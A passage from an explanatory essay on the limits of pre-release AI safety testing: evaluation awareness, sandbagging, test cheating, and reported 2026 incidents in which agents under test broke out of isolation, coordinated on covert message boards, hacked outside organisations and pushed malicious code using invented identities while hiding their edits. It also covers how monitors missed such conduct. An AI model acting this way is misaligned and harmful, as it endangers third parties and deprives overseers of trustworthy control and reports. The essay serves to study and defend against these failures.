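Srivastava uses this to derive a limit on any tester's accuracy. The tester sees a model's answers to *m* randomly drawn questions and has to estimate its rate of harm in use, without knowing whether the model is safe or has the switch. With probability at least (1 − ε)^*m*, the answers don't distinguish the two models, so the tester has to give the same estimate for both. An estimate of zero is wrong by 10,000 per million if the model has the switch, an estimate of 10,000 is wrong by the same amount if it doesn't, and an estimate of 5,000 is wrong by 5,000 either way.

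The theorem says that the tester's average error, on whichever of the two models is worse for the tester, is at least (δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*. Here *L* is the difference in average harm between switch on and switch off, on a scale from 0 to 1. With *L* = 1, that comes to about 2,300 harmful results per million uses. (Applying the argument about the two guesses directly gives about 4,500, so the theorem is, if anything, too kind to testers.)

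The tester could ask more questions, but would need about ln(20)/ε of them, or 300,000 in this example, for a 95% chance of turning the switch on at least once. That many short written questions would be affordable, but 300,000 long hacking runs at $10 each would cost $3 million. The tester also doesn't know ε, so there is no obvious point at which to stop.

Good testers follow up odd answers instead of drawing all their questions at random. Srivastava has a theorem for them too, but it is much weaker. The guaranteed error is (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε), or about 2 harmful results per million in the example, compared with 2,300 for the random tester. The proof scatters the inputs that turn on the switch at random, so they come up as rarely in real use as in tests. Srivastava acknowledges this and gets the large gap back by borrowing an assumption from cryptography, that some functions are practically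 impossible to reverse without a secret key. A model's switch could then be on in every real use, yet no feasible amount of questioning could distinguish the model from a safe one. But someone in the real-world setting has to hold the key, and the result fails if testers can run the function forwards themselves. This sounds more like a model that somebody sabotaged than one that picked up a bad habit in training.

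These limits all concern the worst model that fits the description, and they assume the tester has no access to real use. They don't show that any actual model has such a switch.

### Models that look alike

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues that if two models would produce the same results with the same probabilities under a given set of tests, no analysis of those results can tell them apart, however differently the models would act elsewhere. A good result may therefore come from a model that is safe everywhere or from one that is safe only under the conditions tested.

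Santos-Grueiro built one such look-alike to show that they can exist. After ordinary fine-tuning, the small model Llama-3.2-3B complied perfectly when its prompt openly signalled an evaluation, but behaved differently when the prompt only implied one.

Stated like this, the result is close to a truism, and it applies to job interviews as well as to language models. It is still useful because developers can easily mistake "the model did this in none of our tests" for "the model has no tendency to do this". Good test results support the second claim only to the extent that unsafe look-alikes are improbable. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests find real faults, but adds that a look-alike may result from brittleness as well as strategy, and that the tests can't distinguish these causes either.

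How likely an unsafe model is to look safe in testing depends on how real models behave. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. Research from 2026 suggests that evidence for one of these should not be treated as evidence for the others, though it often is.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

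In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of 746 interactions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked whether each was a test. They wrote or collected 20 versions of the question. For each model, they used up to five, choosing those that brought out most of its ability to recognize tests on a separate sample.

The measure is the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model in each company's family scored highest in that family, with scores rising from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI and from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google. Developers have since released stronger models than these, which probably score higher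 still.

Li and colleagues also found that such measurements go wrong easily. Every model judged records written by Claude models to be more like real use than records written by GPT or Gemini models. Which model had written a record explained 11.25% of the variation in the scores, when it should have explained none. The wording of the question could also change the results greatly. GPT-5.4 classed at most 5% of the records from some software and office tasks as tests when the researchers asked about the motive behind the tasks, but more than 89% when they asked where the same records came from.

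An AUROC of 0.89 is well short of what the worked example needs. If a model's scores for tests and for real use followed two bell curves of equal width, and its threshold were halfway between them, it would mistake about one test in five for real use. A model that misbehaved whenever it thought a conversation was real would then misbehave on about 1,900 of 10,000 test questions, and its developer would almost certainly notice. For that rate to fall to 1 in 100,000, the model would need to be far better at spotting tests, or its misbehavior would have to depend on something much narrower than whether a conversation seems real.

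The scores also come from asking models whether an interaction was a test. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, because a model that can't tell when asked is unlikely to work it out by itself. That is reasonable if the model answers honestly, but they say neither they nor earlier researchers have tested whether it does.

Smaller open-weight models are worse at recognizing tests. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 of these models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. When asked to classify 500 chat conversations, 24 of the 37 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Training a model to follow instructions raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while making it ten times larger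 raised it by about 0.07.

Much of this ability came from recognizing the format of a prompt. Nayan and colleagues used a second set of 5,733 prompts in which layout and purpose varied independently, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some tests looked like casual chat. The best score fell to 0.622, and Google's Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, barely better than chance. "Aware" seems too strong a word for a model that is reacting to a multiple-choice layout. But if the layout changes how the model behaves, the test results are misleading whether or not the model is aware of the test.

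### Do they say so?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers search this text for remarks such as "this appears to be a test". In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, recalls the alarm when an early model made such remarks in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. Apollo later saw them in up to a third of the runs in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet schemed, according to Li and colleagues. Anthropic saw the rate rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

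These rates depend heavily on the test. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models stayed below 5% in every condition. Tests of scheming put a model in a dramatic situation with an obvious temptation, so it isn't surprising that models comment more in them.

A fall in how often a model mentions being tested is harder to interpret than a rise. Forkast, a news site, reports that in Apollo's alignment tests GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, against 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol may have noticed tests less often, or it may have noticed just as often but written it down less. OpenAI cautioned against taking the fall as good news, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR (2026), which also tested the model before release, wanted to be sure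 that continued training wasn't just making models better at evading monitoring. It concluded that testing before release can't establish this, and that outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to do so.

There is direct evidence that models can detect a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the written answers of six open-weight models with their internal activity. In each model, a pattern of internal activity separated test questions from ordinary chat with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to 1,000 questions from an honesty test contained no sign that it was aware of being tested. Across questions, the correlation between the internal and written measures never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models it was lower than the best correlation a random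 pattern achieved.

The internal pattern may partly reflect format, since ordinary chat differs from an honesty test in many ways besides its purpose. But the low correlation means that a developer can't assume a model didn't notice it was being tested just because its written reasoning doesn't mention it.

Some of what models write is also ambiguous. In an example from Apollo Research, a model works out in detail how its environment is likely to be scored, and refers to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this kind of reasoning "metagaming", in which a model thinks about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it as well as about the task. It uses "oversight gaming" for cases where the model acts on those thoughts in a way that undermines what the result was meant to show. Metagaming does not always lead to oversight gaming.

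OpenAI found more evidence of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz thinks it safe to assume that later models in the series will always be aware that they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. Two data points are too few to support that prediction, but it may be a sensible assumption for someone designing a test.

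### Does it change what they do?

Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment. The model's outputs included statements that it was being tested so often that the evaluator thought its own results unreliable. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, identifies the evaluator as Apollo Research and the model as Claude Opus 4.6. The refusal was sensible because a clean result would have been equally consistent with a model that always behaves well and one that does so only when it detects a test. But the refusal shows only that the evaluator couldn't rule out a difference in behaviour between tests and ordinary use. Testing for that difference requires an experiment that changes the model's awareness of being tested and keeps everything else the same.

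Researchers have edited models' written reasoning to test whether remarks about being tested affect behavior, and their results conflict. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Knecht and colleagues (2026) inserted such remarks into the reasoning of open-weight models, or removed them, and the answers changed slightly at most. Schoen and colleagues made similar edits in 2025 and found that they changed how often a model took covert actions. In the study of 15 models, discarding every transcript with a remark about testing changed the main comparison by no more than 0.002, but the remarks were too rare for this to make much difference.

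Anthropic researchers suppressed internal activity associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then put the model in scenarios designed to tempt it to misbehave. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that the model became more likely to misbehave in some cases. According to Longterm Wiki, the rate of remarks about testing fell from 80% to between 0% and 40%, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Such interventions can also damage a model in other ways, so lost awareness may not explain the whole rise. Still, a developer who had relied on the original 0% would have been too optimistic about the model's behaviour.

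The results from editing text and from changing internal activity may be compatible. If a model's words are only loosely connected to its internal recognition of a test, as Heidari and colleagues found, deleting a sentence from the reasoning doesn't remove the recognition. The finding that stated awareness has little effect would then apply only to the statement. It is a reason not to rely on the rate of such remarks, whether it is high or low. It doesn't show that recognising a test has no effect, and the models in the experiments also differ in size and training.

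Nayan and colleagues took a simpler route and changed what they told the model. They gave 35 open-weight models 200 harmful requests, either plain or with a sentence about the situation added:

| What the prompt added | Average share of harmful requests that models carried out |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.0% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |

The results in the second and third rows both moved towards safety, by similar amounts. If these models behaved well for examiners and badly in private, the two rows would have moved in opposite directions. Perhaps any sentence suggesting that the answer matters makes these models more careful. The averages conceal larger changes in individual models, the largest being a drop of 44.3 percentage points. Out of 140 combinations of model and wording, 21 showed a statistically significant effect. The researchers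 found almost no difference between results on identical harmless prompts, so noise in the set-up is unlikely to explain these effects.

The same paper's abstract calls benchmark results "optimistic upper bounds" on safety. The experiment doesn't really support that as a general rule, because models sometimes behaved less safely when a situation was called hypothetical, which makes it more like a test. The paper's other main conclusion seems better supported. Across its experiments, only one of 15 correlations between different measures of awareness was significant (−0.79, between skill at detecting tests and resistance to changes in wording). So a developer can't use a model's skill at detecting tests to predict how much its conduct will change.

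### Holding back, cheating and playing along

"Sandbagging" is deliberate underperformance on a test. It matters most for capability evaluations, where a high score leads to restrictions instead of release. Kestrel's model entered 12 of 20 networks, or 60%, which was above the 50% threshold. If it had deliberately failed on three of those 12, it would have scored 45%, and Kestrel would have had no reason to delay the release.

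OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in an adversarial test where OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, it deliberately underperformed without being detected. OpenAI also rates the model less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. Neither finding shows that the model deliberately underperforms when nobody has asked it to, and OpenAI's tests generally found it better behaved than its predecessor. But developers who hoped to catch deliberate underperformance by reading the model's reasoning can no longer rely on that.

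Without that reassurance, ordinary fluctuations in scores are hard to interpret. Mowshowitz observed that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests and worried about sandbagging, though he admitted that the worry was a general one and not specific to those scores. Chance or a change in training priorities would also produce a small drop.

A model can also raise its score by exploiting the test. When METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The final measurement depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts, so a developer couldn't safely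 compare it with a threshold.

A model may also behave worse because it takes the test for a game. Li and colleagues point out that a model may do bad things in a simulation because it has worked out that they have no consequences. In Nayan and colleagues' study, describing a harmful request as hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. The AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out more unsanctioned attacks than its predecessors, but the finding came from an environment simulated by other language models, and GPT-6 Astra may have recognised that it was simulated. That would make the result somewhat less alarming. However, the targets in the 2026 incidents were real, and a model that is careless with anything resembling a game is dangerous when a real situation resembles one.

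If a model recognises a test, its score can therefore be too high or too low, and the developer usually doesn't know which. A safety margin like the one Anthropic used in 2023 protects only against underestimating the danger.

### Making tests more realistic

Models can recognise many tests by their format, so testers can make the tests look more like ordinary work. Longterm Wiki reports that a realism filter in Petri 2.0, a version of Anthropic's open-source tool for auditing models, cut evaluation awareness by 47.3%. EvalDetectBench can help reduce the rest, because a developer can run a planned test through it and rebuild the scenarios that models recognise most easily. Models recognise some benchmarks very easily. On one group of those that Li and colleagues examined, three leading models gave an average score above 0.83, where 1 means that every version of the question led the model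 to call a record a test.

However, rewriting a test has unpredictable effects. Nayan and colleagues replaced questions that ask a model whether it is under its developer's oversight with neutral paraphrases. Thirteen of 36 models became significantly less accurate, and the paraphrases pushed different models in opposite directions. Even where rewriting drove a model's answers below chance, a measurement of its internal activity still separated tests from real use with an AUROC above 0.98. Nobody knows whether this internal distinction or the confusion in its answers would determine how the model behaves in a more serious case.

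What a test measures also limits how realistic it can be. To find out whether a model would sabotage its developer, testers have to give it an opportunity, and obvious opportunities for sabotage are rare in ordinary work. If testers make the opportunity less obvious, they need many more runs before the model comes across it.

### Building tests from real use

Taking the test questions from real use addresses Srivastava's problem more directly, because it makes ε about as large as δ. If the switch comes on in 1 of every 100 real conversations, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one where it does. Reaching the same chance with the developer's own questions took 300,000 of them.

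According to Li and colleagues, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a way to do this in 2025. The developer takes a real conversation with an older model, removes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Longterm Wiki reports "far lower" rates of test awareness in OpenAI's tests of this kind. The rest of the conversation still contains traces of the older model. Even after Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the final messages, the identity of the original model explained 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in how test-like the conversations seemed. They recommend using conversations from the same model family where possible.

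Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its own internal use of Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI reports that the model received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tasks were a random sample, they had a 95% chance of including any given condition that arises once in 18,000 such tasks, which is far better coverage than most hand-built tests offer. But including a condition helps only if the monitor recognises the misbehaviour. The simulation also has to make up the files and replies that a real task would have produced, which could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

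Past use also reflects what past models could do. GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for hacking. Few people will have given an older model a job that only GPT-6 Astra could finish, so old conversations contain little evidence of how GPT-6 Astra would handle one. Developers also have the best material, but much of it is private, so Li and colleagues had to assemble their real conversations from public sources. They warn that these probably don't match any company's actual traffic.

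### Reading and adjusting a model's internal activity

As a model works, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Researchers can fit a "probe", a simple formula, to detect from those numbers whether the model is treating its input as a test. They can also "steer" the model during a test by adding a pattern to the numbers, such as the one that goes with real use.

In the clearest success, Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during evaluations and to leave them out in real use. Steering the model towards real use made it add fewer type hints in tests, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. Hua and colleagues could check the result because they knew how the model was supposed to behave outside tests. Nobody knows this for a commercial model, so if steering doesn't change its behaviour,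 evaluators can't tell whether the model was already behaving as it would in real use or the steering failed.

Internal measurements can also reveal changes that don't show in a model's answers. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained two small open-weight models on medical advice, varying the subtly harmful share from none to all. In Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, measurements of internal activity moved steadily as the harmful share rose, but answers to questions about self-interest, oversight and harmful requests didn't move until that share reached 90%. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the answers shifted steadily too.

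Kaplan found no sign that evaluation awareness was responsible, though the study couldn't rule it out. The result still resembles Srivastava's set-up, with "reasoning off" as the switch. A developer that tests only with reasoning on will miss how the model behaves for customers who turn reasoning off to save money. Testing the model both ways is an easy remedy that needs no probe.

Srivastava's paper gives a formula for how many samples are enough when testers have a probe. Let γ (gamma) be the share of switched-on cases that the probe catches, plus the share of switched-off cases that it correctly clears, minus one. Then (18/(γ²*e*²)) × ln(12/η) samples are enough to estimate the rate of harm in real use to within *e*, with a probability η (eta) of a larger error. This number no longer depends on how rare the condition is in tests. If the probe is right 90% of the time in both cases, about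 1.5 million samples are enough to get within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

The formula for probes also requires samples from real use, which the tester doesn't have in the paper's other theorems. Anyone who has those samples and can recognise harm in the outputs could count the harmful ones without a probe. By a standard statistical bound, that would take about 18,000 samples. Most of the improvement therefore comes from seeing real use. A probe is more useful when harm is hard to recognise in an output, or when a tendency shows up inside the model before it has led to any harm.

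It is uncertain whether current probes are good enough for that. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, says it isn't clear whether existing methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioural tests handle badly. Probes also require access that outsiders seldom get. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol through OpenAI's online interface, with access to two versions of the model and its unedited reasoning. METR could therefore read everything the model wrote down, but couldn't put a probe inside the model.

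## Does testing happen early enough?

Kestrel began testing when its model was almost ready for sale. By then the weights had been on its servers for weeks, and its programmers had probably started using the model to write code. If a thief had copied the weights during those weeks, or the model had damaged Kestrel's systems, even a perfect test before release would have come too late.

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* described three dangers that don't depend on customers using a model. Someone may steal its weights. Employees may misuse a powerful model that nobody outside the company knows about. An AI agent, a model that works through long tasks with software tools, may pursue aims that nobody gave it, during training or in the company's own work. Manufacturers test cars, toys and medicines before selling them because most of the danger is to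 the customer. Testing AI just before release makes sense if most of its danger also comes from customers, but it can come too late for these three dangers.

Theft of a model's weights is the hardest of these to undo. A company can take a model offline to stop customers from misusing it, and can stop its staff from using it, but once training has produced the weights, someone can steal them for as long as they exist. METR therefore wanted developers to secure the weights of today's models before building stronger ones.

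METR also wanted AI developers to forecast what a model would be able to do before training it, test it for dangerous abilities before staff used it widely, and monitor that use. It still thought that testing before release was probably necessary. Some of METR's advice was not new, since Anthropic's 2023 policy already called for tests during training.

In 2026, AI agents attacked real outside systems in three sets of incidents. None involved a thief or a dishonest employee, so they are evidence only about METR's third danger. In every case the agents did the damage during a safety test, a possibility METR had not listed.

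### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was Internal Model 1, a research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI never meant to release Internal Model 1. The test was ExploitGym, in which a model has to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag, as proof.

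The trouble started during training. On 12 May, an agent that should have been working alone left a note for other agents in a shared software service, asking for a missing file. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet, which it should not have been able to do. A team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of activity in late May. But when the agents' traffic crashed the service in early July, the people in charge of the response didn't know that agents had been using it as a message board, or what that meant. They rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board.

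Over the next few days, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Then they returned to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own security alert went off. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data. METR and Redwood Research independently investigated the agents' behaviour and published their report on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's.

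The agents were trying to pass the test. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Most of the agents had already got the flag by cheating. But some had read online that the test also checked how a model got the flag, so they kept looking for the proper solution, including on other companies' computers. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the attack didn't raise the agents' scores.

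Some agents read the message board, decided that the others were doing something unethical and left. Another hesitated because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, but when a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the post as authorisation.

OpenAI had automatic monitors that read its models' reasoning during many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not during these tests. The company estimates that its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, although hindsight may have influenced that estimate. The tests also ran without the protections included in customers' versions. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that the instructions and harness used in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Even with that reduction, a model that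 had compromised infrastructure in one run in five would still do so in about one run in 500, and developers run tests like these many thousands of times.

Internal Model 1 was never going to be released, so no test tied to a release would have caught it. But there were earlier signs in a training run that contributed to the model. When OpenAI reviewed that run, it found that unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had both become more common as training went on.

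In response, OpenAI locked away the model's weights and paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. California later sued the company over the break-in.

### The AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in, the AI Security Institute's (AISI) security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test machines. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing a new simulated network with an older one, in 122 runs across seven models. It had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access, to give the models what a capable human attacker has. The agents therefore did not need to escape to reach the internet.

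AISI counted 19 actions that agents took against real people or organisations, across ten of the 122 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, both in one of its 35 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of its 43 runs, a figure that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives.

That is 21% of runs for one model and 3% for the other, but neither figure is a good estimate of how often the model would do this again. The usual formulas for estimating a failure rate assume that runs are independent, and these runs were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts it had made, and later agents found and used them.

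In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. It admits that in several cases only human vigilance, not any technical barrier, stopped the agent from succeeding.

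The test was partly to blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. But agents also attacked in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI hadn't told them to leave real people alone, because it didn't think models with alignment training needed to be told. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgment soon enough.

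### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on 30 July that Anthropic had found three incidents, involving three models and three outside organisations, in more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. All three happened in tests run with the security firm Irregular. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet, although the models had been told it wasn't.

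In August, while gathering records to give to METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, dating from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed.

| Model | What it did | What it concluded about its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet examined this in depth |
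| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target; downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | The company was real but part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Everything was simulated, despite strong evidence that it was not |
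| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated organisations' accounts, then stopped | It was on a copy of the whole internet; later, that the internet was real |

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first pass picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. If each serious incident had the same independent chance of being found, finding all four known ones is compatible with a search that misses as many as half of all serious incidents.

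The January incident suggests that testing earlier is not enough. Anthropic tested this model before release, and the model attacked real systems during the test, but the company didn't find out for about seven months. A capability evaluation records whether the model captured the flag. Somebody has to read the transcript to learn what else it did, and the runs in these incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk tests but mostly ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

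In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After several weeks of experiments, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. It had seen milder forms of both before, but its pre-release checks had not shown that they could be this severe. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation. In the terms of *Declare and Justify*, the testers had not thought of every relevant threat.

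### Would the models do it again?

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the AISI scenario in simulation to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked real people. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Mythos 5 was the most prominent case, but models from other companies gave similar results.

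Anthropic's experiments on its Mythos 5 incident support the same conclusion. Researchers restarted the model partway through the original run and edited what it saw. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

These results weaken a common excuse for bad behaviour in tests, that the model knew it was only a test. If Mythos 5 attacks about as often when it has good reason to think the victim is real, its stated belief in a simulation can't be what leads it to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real. AISI (2026) points out in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that such behaviour also matters outside tests, because models increasingly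 carry out long tasks without human supervision.

In a simulated Anthropic exercise whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness of being evaluated.

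Biased reasoning has become less common across Anthropic's released models. Anthropic favours training as the explanation, and adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test that the model had not seen. The rival explanation is that newer models behave better because they recognise tests more often.

Both explanations could be partly right, and it isn't obvious whether awareness should make a model more or less likely to do harm. In Anthropic's replays, the newer models did harm only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. If believing in a simulation makes a model bolder, models that notice simulations more often should attack more. Awareness could explain the improvement only if the newer models believed something slightly different, that somebody is judging their conduct and not just their score. Replays alone can't distinguish between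 the two explanations, because every replay is a test. Anthropic says it is cautious about how far its results apply to the real world.

### Realistic tests and sealed tests

The realism that made these tests dangerous also made them informative. AISI removed the safeguards and allowed internet access because someone attacking a real company may face neither safeguards nor a closed network. Glazunov and Brand found that testing a model without good tools can badly understate its ability. Sealing off a test removes some of those tools and may also make the test easier for the model to detect. But giving the model everything a real attacker has makes the test close to a real attack.

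Cost adds to the same pressure. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that clients of EquiStamp, a company that builds tests, wanted a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark. The new version would use serious software flaws that nobody had yet published. A single such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so the flaws for twenty tasks, the number in Kestrel's test, would cost $1 million to $2 million. EquiStamp's chief executive said that the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices. One leading AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet, which would cost much less but put strangers' systems at risk.

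A benchmark needs tasks that today's models fail, or testers can't use it to tell when a new model is better. But a persistent agent that can't find a permitted solution starts to look for one that isn't permitted, as happened with ExploitGym's 198 unsolved tasks. Anthropic now asks its partners to check that each task has a solution. Testers can do this when they already know the answer, but not when the test is meant to show whether a model can find something that no human has found.

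Clear instructions also help. Anthropic now wants every prompt to state which targets and actions the exercise allows, and to phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of as facts ("You do not have internet access"). A false statement of fact gives the model a reason to doubt everything else it sees. But a tester who spells out the limits learns only whether the model obeys them, not what it would do for a customer who forgot to set any.

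It makes sense to measure a model's ability in a sealed environment with strict limits, and to study what it does without limits in a simulation where it can't affect real people. The AI Security Institute took the second approach with GPT-6 Astra, which invented identities and deceived simulated developers. This result has the same weakness as the replays, since it comes from an invented world.

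A sealed test isn't perfectly safe either. OpenAI thought it had isolated Internal Model 1, but the agents found flaws in the isolation that OpenAI didn't know about. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that it is hard to build a box that will hold something much smarter than its builder. This is a particular problem for sealed hacking tests, because they measure the abilities a model would need to escape.

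### What the testers changed

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and announced on 1 October, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it could resume most of its work. It had first promised to tighten limits on internet access, monitor tests while they run, and review how it designs them. Its testers must now justify internet access each time instead of having it by default.

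Anthropic paused its tests as well and added a monitor that can block an action before it happens, end the task and alert a person. Partners that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards should now seal their environments by default. They should check the seal before each evaluation, and first ask the model, under close supervision, to look for a way out. Some tests may still need the internet, and for those Anthropic will work out with the testers whether they can reliably spot and stop a model that goes out of bounds.

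Blocking an action as it happens seems to protect better than reading the transcript later. When Anthropic tried its monitors on the incidents, the live ones reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event missed what Mythos 5 had done, because the model insisted that everything was simulated and the monitor also accepted this.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That rule addresses a failure in May, when one team saw the warning signs but the people who could have acted on them didn't see them.

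Developers also now run some checks during training, when they can still change what the model learns. In February, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to please an imaginary reviewer, even on tasks that didn't mention one. It discarded three days of training, fixed the exercises responsible and restarted from an earlier copy of the model. Later it deliberately trained a model on 80 real exercises that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems, while Anthropic's released models did nothing as severe. This suggests that some of the behaviour behind the summer's incidents comes from flawed training exercises, which a developer can find and fix long before there is a finished model to test.

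If the results of monitoring a model during training affect its rewards, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of learning to behave well. Anthropic says it adapted its training monitor to avoid encouraging this.

### From testing a model to assessing a company

The internal research model in Anthropic's third incident was about as capable as Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not intend it for general release. A rule requiring tests before every release would not have applied to it, or to OpenAI's Internal Model 1, yet both got into other organisations' systems. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wrote on X that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm". AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise describes risks as now emerging earlier, during development.

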